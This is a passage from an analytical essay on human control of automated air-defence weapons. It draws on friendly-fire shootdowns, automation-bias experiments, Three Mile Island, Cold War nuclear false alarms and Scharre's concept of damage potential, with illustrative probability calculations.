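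In each case, a warning light or one sentence at a handover could have conveyed the most useful missing fact. The Tornado's crew needed to know that their transponder was not working, the tactical director that "ready" would launch a missile, and the cruiser's new watch that the IFF was unreliable. With that information, nobody would have had to diagnose the fault in the last minute before firing, a task that people did badly.

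### Would the weapons have done better alone?

Autonomy alone would not have corrected any of these errors. With the same criteria and the same missing reply, a Patriot that fired by itself would also have attacked the Tornado, possibly sooner. In the F/A-18 case, the standby rule had at least kept the launchers on standby until the director's order. A battery with its launchers ready from the start could have fired as soon as the false track met its rules.

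The *Gettysburg* case is harder to judge. An autonomous system might have used the information the crew overlooked, the friendly symbols and the jets' approach path, if its designers had specified how to weigh it. It might equally have fired on all three aircraft. The public accounts do not explain why the crew did not fire on the third, so it would be wrong to credit their judgement with saving it.

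These cases are also on record because people failed to stop a shot. When an operator spots a false track and holds fire, there may be no inquiry or report. The near misses that Hawley mentions from 1991 survive only as anecdotes. Without a count of such near misses, three shootdowns cannot show how often human control fails, or whether an uncrewed weapon would hit fewer friendly aircraft.

No one can say how much each cause contributed. The Defense Science Board warned that there was often too little data to establish exactly what had failed in the incidents of 2003. The Tornado board of inquiry judged that a working Mode 4 reply would have prevented the attack, and that most other changes would have made it less likely. A weapon without a crew would avoid problems with operators' training and trust. The broad criteria, missing codes and failed transponder would remain, and safety would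 depend even more on designers and commanders finding such faults beforehand.

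## Why do operators under time pressure miss a malfunction?

No operator in the shootdowns over Iraq and the Red Sea realised in time that a fault was causing the apparent threat. Training and fear explain part of this. But even a calm operator who reasoned perfectly would find a fault harder to recognise during an attack, because an attack produces many of the signs that would otherwise indicate a fault.

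### The same label in quiet times and under attack

An illustrative example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a battery has an identifier that labels each track either "friendly" or "unknown", and that it behaves as follows:

- A working identifier labels 1% of friendly aircraft and 95% of hostile missiles "unknown".
- A failed identifier labels every friendly aircraft "unknown", and still 95% of hostile missiles.
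- Before any track appears, there is a 5% chance that the identifier has failed.

In quiet times, let 1 track in 1,000 be hostile. Out of 100,000 tracks, 99,900 are then friendly and 100 are hostile. A working identifier labels 999 of the friendly tracks and 95 of the hostile ones "unknown", which is 1.094% of the total. A failed identifier labels 99,900 and 95, or 99.995%. Bayes' rule combines these figures with the 5% chance of failure. After one "unknown",

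chance of failure = (0.05 × 0.99995) / (0.05 × 0.99995 + 0.95 × 0.01094) ≈ 83%

A single "unknown" on a quiet day is therefore a good reason to call a technician.

Under attack, let half of all tracks be hostile. A working identifier now labels 48% of tracks "unknown" (half of 1% plus half of 95%), and a failed one labels 97.5% (half of 100% plus half of 95%). The same calculation gives

chance of failure = (0.05 × 0.975) / (0.05 × 0.975 + 0.95 × 0.48) ≈ 10%

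The label and the equipment are the same as before, but a working identifier now produces so many "unknowns" that one more is little evidence of a malfunction.

The crew's more urgent problem is whether the track is a missile. If the identifier works, 47.5 of every 48 "unknowns" are hostile missiles, so the operator can be 99% sure of a threat. If it has failed, 47.5 of every 97.5 are hostile missiles, and the probability of a threat is 49%.

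| | Quiet times | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Tracks that are hostile | 0.1% | 50% |
| Tracks a working identifier labels "unknown" | 1.1% | 48% |
| Tracks a failed identifier labels "unknown" | Almost 100% | 97.5% |
| Chance of failure after one "unknown" | 83% | 10% |
| Chance that an "unknown" is hostile, if the identifier works | 9% | 99% |
| Chance that an "unknown" is hostile, if it has failed | 0.1% | 49% |

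An operator who allowed for the possibility that the identifier had failed would put the probability of a real threat at 94%. One who assumes that it works is only five points too confident on average, so the assumption will rarely look like a mistake. But in the few batteries where the identifier has failed, about half of the contacts it identifies as missiles are friendly aircraft.

Seeing more tracks helps the crew recognise a failure, but only slowly during an attack. In quiet times, an "unknown" label is about 91 times as likely from a failed identifier as from a working one. Under attack it is only twice as likely, so each further "unknown" doubles the odds of a failure. If the labels are independent of one another, the crew needs five "unknowns" in a row before failure becomes more likely than not, and it may have to decide about the first track before it sees the others.

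A track whose identity the crew already knows is much more useful for detecting a failure. If a pilot confirms by radio that a track is his own aircraft, and the screen still labels it "unknown", the chance that the system has failed rises to 84%, even during an attack. The attack makes the fault hard to see because the crew doesn't know which tracks are friendly.

### Following a false instruction

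Most operators judge the machine by how useful it has usually been to them, rather than calculating like this. Psychologists have measured what happens when people do this and the machine is wrong.

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on research with the psychologist Kathleen Mosier, describes an experiment with 80 students in a simulated cockpit. Each student used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching a set of gauges and a map, and had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a waypoint. Half the students also had a computer aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a false instruction at six others. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

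Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 (41%) of the six events it did not announce, while students without an aid missed an average of 0.18 (3%) of the same events. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 (65%) of the six false instructions, although the correct reading was on the same screen.

Yet the aid improved the students' overall performance. Those who had it handled about 89 of the 100 events correctly, compared with about 84 for those without it. Relying on the aid was sensible because it usually helped, but it led to errors on the few occasions when the aid failed. A crew whose identifier is usually right also has good reason to rely on it, but a single error can kill a pilot.

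The students underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. Those who felt they could leave responsibility to the aid made more errors of both kinds. Asking crew members whether they trust their equipment is therefore a poor way to predict whether they will check a label.

A follow-up experiment with 144 students tested some obvious remedies. Pairs did no better than students working alone. Displaying the word "Verify" beside each instruction made no difference, nor did telling students that they must check every instruction. Teaching them about the two kinds of error reduced the false instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but they missed just as many unannounced events. The result for pairs is the most worrying for air defence, where a second operator is supposed to be a safeguard. Two people who rely on the same display can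 share its errors, much as two channels that run the same program do.

These were students earning course credit, and professionals might do better. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits in simulated flights that gave them chances to make the same errors. Holding pilots accountable for their performance made no significant difference, but pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. Careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable, however, so this does not prove that feeling accountable makes people careful.

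When the pilots explained their decisions, they also tended to "remember" readings that had not been there but would normally have accompanied the event. An honest crew can therefore tell investigators about readings that never appeared, so recorded data are a better guide to what the screen showed.

Experiments have found several reasons why people follow a false instruction from an automated aid. Some never look at the other readings. Others look at them but trust the aid more, and others look directly at the contradictory reading without taking it in. Requiring operators to check a second source addresses only the first problem, which may be why ordering students to verify had so little effect.

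### Long reliable service and the monitoring job

When a fault stays hidden for years, the system appears to work well all that time, and this makes people less watchful. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites David Lyell and Enrico Coiera's 2016 review of experiments, which found that people make significantly more automation bias errors with an aid that is constantly very accurate than with one whose accuracy varies.

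Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh ran the classic experiment on missed malfunctions in 1993. Volunteers who were not pilots steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automatic system monitored the engines, and they had to step in when that system missed a problem. They caught about a third of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when its reliability kept rising and falling. Volunteers who only had to watch the engines caught nearly all of the failures, so the misses came from divided attention as well as from trust in the automatic system.

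Air-defence crews get even less practice at catching failures than those volunteers did. If a fault arises once per 10,000 hours, the illustrative rate used earlier for a battery, an operator who spends 1,000 hours at the console before moving to another job has slightly less than a 10% chance of ever seeing it. Experiments suggest that seeing even one failure changes people's behaviour more than a long run of success does.

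This kind of complacency fits the Patriot crews of 2003 well but the *Gettysburg* poorly, because the cruiser's IFF had failed often and the watch on duty had not heard about it.

UNIDIR notes that, according to aerospace research, giving a machine more autonomy can increase the mental workload of the person supervising it. That person may lose track of what the system is doing and then have to work it out when time is shortest. Skitka's results give this limited support. Students with the aid found the task as hard as the others did, and they were no better at keeping the marker on its target.

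Hawley describes why this is a particular problem for a weapon with a human on the loop. Operators learn about the situation through the same computer they are supposed to supervise. If the computer misclassifies a track, the status display will usually show the same error. Hawley also points out that the Patriot's automatic mode is mostly all-or-nothing, with few points at which operators can influence an engagement once it is under way. Operators who can only let the system run or stop it get little practice in the smaller judgements that might reveal a fault.

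According to Scharre, the delay before anyone can correct a malfunctioning system includes the time a person needs to understand that it is misbehaving and choose a response. If an operator needs forty seconds to notice the malfunction, a stop button that works in half a second is of limited use.

### Does less time make people rely on the machine more?

Military experiments provide less evidence than one would hope on whether time pressure makes operators miss malfunctions, though it seems obvious that it should. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify ten aircraft each as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. After their first answer, respondents usually received advice that the survey attributed to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The advice was right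 or wrong at random.

Participants changed their answer 23% of the time when they received advice. In the harder rounds they had seven seconds instead of ten to identify the aircraft, and were three to four percentage points more likely to change their answer. But those rounds also hid more of the aircraft, so the increase may have come from the worse picture, the shorter time or both.

The 23% includes people who rightly gave up a wrong answer, so it is not a measure of automation bias either. Many respondents also had good reason to listen to a second opinion, because they were close to guessing. In practice rounds without time pressure, respondents identified an average of 2.65 aircraft out of five, when tossing a coin would have given 2.5.

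With other factors held constant, respondents with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20% chance of changing their answer on an algorithm's advice. The chance was 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. If crews behave similarly, a short introductory course could make them rely on the machine more than they would with no course.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025 and compared them with 702 of the earlier respondents, who were of similar age and had been to university. After adjustment for factors such as practice scores and attitudes to AI, the cadets adopted the AI's advice when it was wrong in about 8% of cases, and the civilians in about 18%. The cadets switched in 8.5% of cases when the survey described the adviser as thoroughly tested, and in 4.6% when it was described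 as still in testing. The description made little difference to the civilians.

This is good news about military education, but several things limit what it says about a crew in an emergency:

- The comparison of wrong advice covers only the easier rounds, because in the harder ones respondents could not check the answer for themselves. It therefore leaves out the rounds that most resembled an emergency.
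- The cadets were much better at the task. They got 77% of the practice rounds right and the civilians 52%, and people who can do a job themselves have less need of advice. The statistical adjustment may not remove all of that difference.
- The civilians answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI chatbots had become familiar.
- Everyone gave an answer before hearing the advice. An air-defence operator usually sees the machine's label first, and so has no independent judgement to defend.

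Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice about 45% of the time. This may not show that distrust is a bigger problem than excessive trust because, judging by the number of cases, the figure seems to cover every easy round with AI advice. That would include rounds where the advice agreed with the respondent's first answer, and respondents who kept a right answer after the AI confirmed it were not showing distrust.

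The experiments on civilians and students are reasonable evidence that automation bias exists, and the pilots show that professionals have it too, but these results are a poor guide to how strong the bias is in a real crew. A missile crew knows its equipment far better than a survey respondent does, which should help. But it also works under orders, fears for its life, and may have learned in training to trust the software, as the Patriot crews had. These experiments don't show which of those influences is stronger, or how many more errors a crew would make if its time were cut from sixty seconds to thirty.

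### The *Vincennes*: correct data, wrong reading

Stress strong enough to narrow a crew's attention is hard to create in a laboratory, so most of what researchers know about it in combat comes from accidents. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian military aircraft also used. About seven minutes later, the cruiser shot down the airliner with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

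The ship's recordings show that the airliner was climbing and sending a civilian transponder code, but crew members reported an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards them. One operator had read a military IFF code, probably from another aircraft near the airport, and the belief that the airliner was an F-14 then spread through the combat information centre. The US Navy's inquiry found that the Aegis system had worked as designed. It concluded that stress and fixation on the task had probably played a major part in the error, and that the crew had unconsciously fitted the data to the attack they expected.

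The display showed altitude as a number but not whether the aircraft was climbing or descending, so an operator had to remember an earlier reading and compare the two. This is easy in an office but much harder in a noisy room during a gun battle, so the design had a latent weakness even though every figure on the screen was correct.

Kahn and colleagues use the *Vincennes* as an example of algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgement. They write that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this identification, citing *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, an earlier report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The claim goes further than the Navy's findings. Aegis supplied the correct altitude and transponder code, but people decided what kind of aircraft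 it was, so it would be more accurate to say that the crew misread correct data.

In either version, the case is a reason not to teach crews simply to distrust their machines. A Patriot crew that had doubted its screen in 2003 might not have shot down the Tornado, but the crew of the *Vincennes* needed to believe what its equipment was showing. In an emergency, operators can find little on the screen to distinguish these two situations.

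Both errors may still come from the crew's expectation of an attack. A crew that expects one will tend to read an ambiguous sign as part of it. The *Vincennes* crew held to this expectation despite a correct altitude reading. A crew could just as easily miss the small inconsistencies that reveal a broken identifier, such as a "missile" that flies at the speed of an aircraft returning home.

### Three Mile Island: which instrument to believe

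Operators can miss a malfunction even when they have more time. On 28 March 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania failed to recognise a stuck valve for more than two hours, and about half of the reactor core melted.

The trouble started when the pumps that supplied cooling water stopped. A relief valve opened to reduce the pressure, as it should, but then failed to close. A light on the control panel went out because the control system had sent the valve a signal to close, but the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. Cooling water kept escaping through the open valve.

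Other readings pointed to the open valve, but each had a plausible explanation. The pipe behind the valve was hot, but the operators expected that because the valve had been leaking before the accident. A gauge showed the water level rising in the pressuriser, a tank they had been trained not to overfill, so they reduced the flow of emergency cooling water. The gauge was accurate, but steam was forming elsewhere in the system, and the level in the pressuriser no longer indicated how much water covered the core. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes. Later that morning, technicians measured core temperatures so high that a supervisor dismissed them as unreliable.

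The operators thus believed a misleading light, and their colleagues rejected accurate temperature readings. Nothing on the panel could have shown them which readings to trust, because it displayed each instrument's measurement but not whether that measurement still meant what it usually did. If each of ten indicators may be either reliable or misleading, there are 1,024 possible combinations. People under pressure look for an explanation that fits most of the readings and treat the rest as errors, rather than working through the combinations.

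A weapon crew has fewer instruments and a simpler machine, but only seconds to work out what is happening. An attack also provides a ready explanation for nearly everything on the screen.

A shift change can help in an emergency, although it is usually seen as a risk. At Three Mile Island, a supervisor arriving for the next shift, who had not spent two hours believing that the relief valve was shut, suggested closing a backup valve in the same line, and that finally stopped the leak. On the *Gettysburg*, the new watch lacked a warning that earlier watches could have given.

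A handover can therefore lose a useful fact or remove a mistaken belief. Two cases, neither of them an experiment, cannot show which happens more often. But they suggest that new operators most need to hear what the equipment has been doing, and may be better off without the old crew's explanation of it.

### When not firing seems worse

A crew may also overlook a malfunction because recognising it would not change what it does. Let F be the loss from shooting down a friendly aircraft, and M the loss from letting a missile through. If firing would stop the missile, and the crew must decide now, firing has the lower expected loss whenever

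chance that the track is hostile > F / (F + M)

If the crew regards the two losses as equal, it should fire when the chance of a threat is above 50%. In the earlier example, that chance is 99% if the identifier works and 49% if it has failed, so the right decision depends on the identifier's state. If the crew instead considers a missile hit three times as bad as the other loss, the threshold falls to 25%. The crew should then fire whether or not the identifier works, so it has no reason to spend its remaining seconds looking for a fault.

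This decision is coherent, but it depends on whose losses count. The missile endangers the crew, while a mistake would harm a pilot or airline passengers. A commander who weighs everyone's losses equally might set a much higher threshold than the crew does. The formula also leaves out the option of waiting, which might have saved the Tornado. Waiting a few seconds for better evidence can help more than reasoning further about the label.

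Crews in the Persian Gulf had a recent example of what could happen if they did not fire. In May 1987, two missiles from an Iraqi aircraft hit the American frigate *Stark*, which had not fired at the aircraft, and killed 37 sailors. When the *Vincennes* was in the same waters fourteen months later, its captain very likely had the *Stark* in mind.

Kahn and colleagues, however, cite laboratory research showing that people generally blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the results are the same. This suggests that operators would hesitate to fire. But a warship under threat is unusual because the captain has a duty to defend the ship, and inaction may kill the crew. None of the experiments described here gave participants a similar choice, so how strongly this motive affects real crews is a matter of judgement. People do sometimes hold back, as a Soviet officer did in 1983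 when his warning system reported American missiles.

### Is an emergency really the hardest time?

Whether an emergency is the worst time to find a fault depends on what the fault does when there is no emergency. In a busy peacetime sky, the crew notices a failed identifier almost at once, because it labels one airliner after another "unknown" and they know that nobody is attacking. An emergency is clearly the worst time to find a fault like this. Each label is then the weakest evidence of a malfunction, the crew has the least time to collect more, and every human tendency described above favours the wrong explanation.

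Other faults give no sign in quiet periods. The failed identifier cannot mislabel aircraft if none fly past, just as the Patriot at Dhahran seemed to work normally until a Scud came. Such faults are hardest to recognise before the emergency. The attack produces the first visible sign, and operators then have only seconds to interpret it correctly and act.

Whether a crew recognises a malfunction also depends on what the malfunction looks like. A blank screen looks like a breakdown in peace or war. The faults hardest to recognise in an emergency are those that look like an enemy, as a false track or a missing IFF reply does, or like safety, as a display with no tracks can. At Dhahran the sign was a missing track, which did not mislead the battalion commander because he could see the Scud on another display. A crew without that second display might have thought there was no missile.

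A fully autonomous weapon has no operator to become complacent or fear for the ship, but software that monitored its own identifier under attack would also calculate only a 10% chance of failure after one "unknown". It could keep an exact count of labels over the previous month and update the odds with every track, which no crew can do. But it would need a realistic failure rate for the identifier, which engineers would have to estimate from tests that may have missed the fault. If they left the possibility of failure out of the program, the weapon would assign every "unknown" in the raid a 99% probability of being a threat.

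## When have people recognised a false warning in time?

People under pressure do sometimes recognise a malfunction. At least three times during the Cold War, officers at missile-warning centres saw signs of a nuclear attack on their screens and correctly decided within minutes that there was none. Their systems were not weapons and could not launch anything by themselves, but the officers, like an air-defence crew, had to judge whether a threat on a screen was real before anyone acted on it.

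### November 1979: a test that looked like an attack

On 9 November 1979, a mass Soviet missile attack appeared on the screens of the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the American and Canadian command that watches for such attacks. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Jimmy Carter, in a report attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), that a simulated attack meant for testing had entered the live warning display and that the system had automatically sent it to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain.

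The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, writes that the operators saw unmistakable signs of an all-out attack on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. Brown conceded that NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the warning was false.

Officers caught the error because Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the American nuclear bombers, and the Pentagon's command centre received some reports directly from the sensors as well as NORAD's processed picture. Within 60 seconds, officers there noticed that the two did not match. The warning satellites and radars were working normally and showed no attack. A conference of senior officers declared the warning false less than six minutes after the first alarm.

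Six minutes was quick, but it may have been too slow for missiles launched from submarines. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents, reports that one American radar network could give only three to seven minutes' warning of a launch near the coast. William Odom, the military assistant to Carter's national security adviser, had faced such a short warning a month earlier. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979), he wrote that one of three West Coast radars had reported "with high confidence" a submarine missile that would land off Oregon. The radar had detected an old rocket body about to fall out of orbit. The Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) reports that Odom wondered how to use the remaining "four or five minutes".

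Before the November alarm, NORAD's staff knew that testing on the live computers was a problem and had asked for a separate machine, but they did not get the money. After the alarm, the Air Force built a separate test facility, which cost $16 million according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981). Nobody established exactly how the simulation had reached the live display, and NORAD's commander later acknowledged that his staff could not reproduce the failure.

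### June 1980: a faulty chip

At about 2.26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June 1980, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC's staff called NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) traced the false warning to a faulty chip.

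NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command centres to check that the lines were open. Each had the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A 46-cent chip in the equipment that prepared these messages failed and began replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random, so that 000 might become 002 or 200. The computers that analysed the sensor data were unaffected, so NORAD's own screens were correct, but its staff had no display of what they were sending to the other centres.

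All the command centres concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. Air Force staff later gave the senators three reasons:

- The sensors had detected no missiles.
- The numbers did not change in any order that a real attack would follow.
- SAC and the Pentagon were seeing significantly different attacks.

The last two signs appeared only because the fault was random. If the chip had sent the same steady, plausible number to every centre, only the sensor readings would have contradicted it.

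NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the error, and on 6 June the false warning appeared again. Some bomber crews started their engines a second time, according to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980). But in July Brown told Carter that NORAD could not make the suspected chip fail again in tests. The fault was intermittent, like the IFF fault on the *Gettysburg*.

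Recognising the error did not stop every response to the warning. On 3 June, an airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat. In November 1979, ten fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft had taken off, without the president on board. All these aircraft could land again, which an interceptor missile cannot do.

### September 1983: Petrov's judgement

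Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had to evaluate the data and report to his superiors. A Soviet counterattack could have followed within minutes of his report.

Petrov judged the alarm false for two reasons, according to WGBH's *Stanislav Petrov, The Man Who Saved the World, Dies at 77* (2017). His training had led him to expect an all-out attack, so a handful of missiles seemed strange, and he did not fully trust the satellite system, which was new. According to RFE/RL, a satellite had registered sunlight reflected off the tops of clouds as a launch, and the program that should have filtered out such reflections had failed.

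The evidence for Petrov's case is weaker than for the American ones, because most of it comes from interviews he gave years later. The popular story may also exaggerate his power. Daily Kos' *World War III almost happened on this day 30 years ago* (2013) says that a report of five missiles, unlike a report of one, automatically alerted the general staff. If so, Petrov could not have kept the alarm from them and could only have told them that he did not believe it. Nobody knows what they would have done if he had confirmed it.

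His two reasons were also weaker than the Americans', because neither came from a second sensor. A new system may be right, and a real attack might begin with a few missiles aimed at command centres. He was correct, but a careful officer could have reached the opposite conclusion from the same evidence.

### Four conditions for recognition

Four conditions helped the officers in these cases, to varying degrees. The crew of a ship or air-defence battery under missile attack can count on few of them.

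| Condition | November 1979 | June 1980 | September 1983 | Ship or battery under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A second source without the fault | Yes, the sensors | Yes, the sensors and NORAD's own screens | Unclear | Sometimes |
| Minutes rather than seconds | Yes, nearly six | Yes | Yes | Rarely |
| A pattern unlike a real attack | No, a realistic simulation | Yes, random numbers | Yes, too few missiles | Rarely |
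| Authority to withhold action | Yes | Yes | Partly | Usually, but at great risk |

The second source mattered most in the American cases. In November 1979 the attack on the screens looked real, but the officers rejected it because the sensors detected nothing. A rough calculation shows how strong such evidence can be. Suppose the satellites and the radars would each miss a real mass attack 5% of the time, independently of each other. They would both miss the same attack only 0.25% of the time, but in a false alarm of this kind they would always detect nothing. If neither detects anything, the odds of a real attack therefore fall by a factor of 400. An officer who was 99% sure of an attack before checking would be only about 20% sure afterwards.

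Checking a second sensor works best when the threat does not exist. A second radar could have exposed the false track behind the loss of the F/A-18 in 2003, if the interference had not affected it too. But the Tornado and the jets that the *Gettysburg* fired at were real aircraft, so another radar would have confirmed that something was approaching. Those crews needed another way to identify the aircraft, such as a voice on the radio or a reliable schedule of returning flights.

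A more obvious difference is time. Nuclear warning staff could telephone one another and hold a conference, whereas the isolated crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute. Software can compare two sources in well under a second, so the shortage of time matters less for an autonomous weapon if it has a second source and its designers have specified what it should do when the two disagree.

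A false warning of an attack on a ship would also not look odd. Petrov doubted his warning because five missiles were too few for the nuclear war he expected, but a single fast object is normal in an attack on a ship. A programmer could make a weapon follow Petrov's reasoning and ignore small attacks, but it would then ignore real ones too.

The officers at the warning centres also had good reason to doubt any alarm. Hart and Goldwater report that the American command centres held 78 conferences in 1979 to evaluate possible threats to North America, and another 69 in the first half of 1980. That is about one every four days, and none of the threats was an attack. The officers' situation was like that of the battery in quiet times in the earlier probability example, where a single "unknown" probably meant a fault. By contrast, Janes reports that the *Gettysburg* belonged to a group that had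 spent several hours defending itself against real missiles and drones.

Nuclear officers would have lost much of this advantage in a crisis. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the National Security Archive summarises, argues that the same false alerts could have been more dangerous during serious tension with Moscow, or if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests. Officials might then have launched the bombers. The alarms of 1979 and 1980 show how well people recognise a malfunction in peacetime, and Sagan's argument is a reason to expect that they would do worse in an emergency.

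Of these conditions, a ship's captain or a battery commander usually has only authority, and not even that when the weapon is in automatic mode. But using that authority to hold fire is riskier for them than waiting was in the nuclear false alarms. A nuclear counterattack would not have stopped the missiles on the screen. The United States might have lost some of its bombers and command posts by waiting, but it might have started a nuclear war by acting on a false alarm. An air-defence missile can stop the attack, so a crew that wrongly holds its fire may die.

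SAC could also take useful, reversible steps. Crews started the bombers' engines and waited, which protected the aircraft in case the attack was real and did little harm when it wasn't. A battery can bring its launchers to ready or warn its neighbours, but no reversible step will stop a missile that is seconds away.

An organisation can give people the authority to question a warning system and still discourage them from using it. Petrov's superiors praised him at first, but later reprimanded him over his paperwork and reassigned him. By his account, the false alarm had embarrassed senior officers and scientists. Other officers who heard of this might have hesitated to question the system.

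If a weapon has no human in the loop, nobody can exercise such authority during an engagement. In the 1980s the Soviet Union developed Perimeter, a semi-automatic system that reduced the human role in its nuclear command. If certain conditions held, such as lost contact with the leadership and nuclear explosions, a few officers in a bunker could launch rockets that transmitted the order to fire. Sunlight on clouds could not have met those conditions by itself. But the system could protect against a false warning only by waiting for bombs to explode, and a ship's defences cannot wait for the missile to hit.

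### How far the successes can be trusted

American officials drew different conclusions from their false alarms. Brown told Carter that the events of November 1979 were reassuring overall, because the design allowed people to override the computer's mistakes. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the system as a whole had worked properly in June 1980. But GAO told Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both views can be true, because people recognised the errors, but only after crews had begun preparing for war.

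Three successes are also a very small sample. Even if they had been picked at random, they would rule out only error rates above 63% at 95% confidence, by the same arithmetic as for weapon tests. But they are famous largely because they were frightening and ended well. The American conference records are a better sample because they include routine cases as well as famous ones, but before June 1980 NORAD did not count how often its own computers and communications equipment produced false data. Its spokesmen estimated two or three times a year.

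Even a complete record of false warnings could not show how often American officers would have dismissed a real nuclear attack, because the Soviet Union never launched one on the United States. An officer who rejected every warning without checking it would have been right every time. Hart and Goldwater saw signs of confusion after the staff had decided that the data of 3 June were false, and questioned whether the same staff could have dealt with a real attack that followed false data.

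The same uncertainty applies to Petrov. If the five missiles had been real, his reasons for doubting them would have been just as good at the time, and his colleagues might not have recognised his mistake until the missiles landed.

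## How much damage can a failure do before anyone stops it?

The officers who rejected the false nuclear alarms had minutes to do so, but a weapon already firing at the wrong targets does more damage every second its crew spends working out what is wrong. Scharre defines an autonomous system's damage potential as the damage it could do, if it went wrong, before a person could correct it.

The damage a failure can do depends on how hazardous the weapon's task is and how much time passes before someone corrects the failure. The hazard depends on what the weapon carries, what it attacks and where. A weapon armed with 2,000-pound bombs is more hazardous than one armed with a taser, and a weapon that targets people endangers civilians more than one that targets radars. The damage a weapon can do before correction also depends on how fast it fires, how much ammunition it has and how far it can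 travel.

### Counting wrong engagements

Scharre gives no formula, but his factors suggest a simple one. For a single weapon,

wrong engagements = firing rate × (time to notice + time to diagnose + time to stop)

A faulty weapon can do no more damage than its ammunition allows. If several weapons share the fault and all encounter the conditions that trigger it, the total damage is the damage from one weapon multiplied by the number of weapons.

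Suppose an air-defence battery with 16 missiles begins to classify friendly aircraft as hostile and fires at one every ten seconds. The crew needs 20 seconds to notice, 30 to understand that the battery is at fault and 10 to shut it down. In that minute the battery fires at six friendly aircraft. If ten batteries share the fault, they fire at 60. If nobody can intervene, the ten batteries fire all 160 of their missiles.

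In this example, halving the time to diagnose the fault saves one or two aircraft per battery, while halving the time to shut it down saves at most one. If the battery fired once a second, it would be empty after 16 seconds, before the crew had noticed anything, so a person on the loop would make no difference to the total. Scharre calls this "the illusion of control" and compares it to giving an inattentive passenger a steering wheel in fast, dense traffic.

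Stopping a weapon can also take an unlimited amount of time. *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash*, a 2015 opinion article in Defense One, points out that the Patriot crews of 2003 could physically reach their system and disable it. A remote "kill switch" works only if the radio link is working and the faulty software still responds to commands.

The formula assumes there are always more wrong targets within range, which is often untrue. At the rate of its first two shots, the *Gettysburg* could have fired nine or ten missiles in the nearly five minutes that passed without a cease-fire order, but accounts mention only three aircraft it was tracking as threats.

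Damage potential also does not account for failures to engage. The battery at Dhahran did not fire at an incoming missile, and 28 soldiers died. With such a fault, the number of missiles that get through depends on how many the enemy launches before somebody notices, not on how much ammunition the battery has.

### One faulty recogniser in four weapons

Scharre compares four weapons that attack radars, two real and two hypothetical, and supposes that all have the same faulty target recogniser, which mistakes friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars.

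The first is the HARM, an American missile that homes in on radar signals. It flies for about four and a half minutes and can search only a small area, so an operator has to launch it at a known or likely radar. The second is the Harpy, the Israeli loitering munition, which can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours. Each can destroy one target. The other two are drones that carry several missiles and return to base. One sends its operators data on each target, perhaps with an image, and waits for their approval before attacking, while the other attacks without needing approval.

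| Weapon | Time to find a wrong target | Most wrong targets per launch | What people can do after the first mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARM | About 4.5 minutes | One | Launch no more |
| Harpy | More than 2.5 hours | One | Launch no more, but perhaps not recall those in the air |
| Drone that needs approval | A few minutes for each missile | One per approval | Refuse the next request |
| Fully autonomous drone | Perhaps 8 to 24 hours | One for every missile it carries | Nothing until it returns or runs out |

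The difference in search time alone has a large effect on the risk. Suppose a friendly radar that the recogniser would misclassify comes into view once every ten hours on average. A HARM has less than a 1% chance of encountering one during its flight, while a Harpy that finds no other target has about a 22% chance. The Harpy's wider search area would increase the gap.

An operator who launches a HARM can consider whether the target radar stands next to a hospital, while one who launches a Harpy can judge only whether attacking radars across the whole area is acceptable.

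The comparison is convincing for the two munitions, but for the drones it depends on Scharre's assumption that the operator gets enough information to make a real decision. If the image is poor and the operator usually trusts the recogniser, the drone that needs approval may also use up its missiles on wrong targets. The Patriot that shot down the Tornado also needed its crew's approval to launch, and the crew gave it.

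Like the Harpy, each drone that attacked Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 could hit only one target. Operators sent about six, so the attack could have produced at most about six wrong engagements. Only the number launched set this limit, because nobody could have stopped the drones afterwards.

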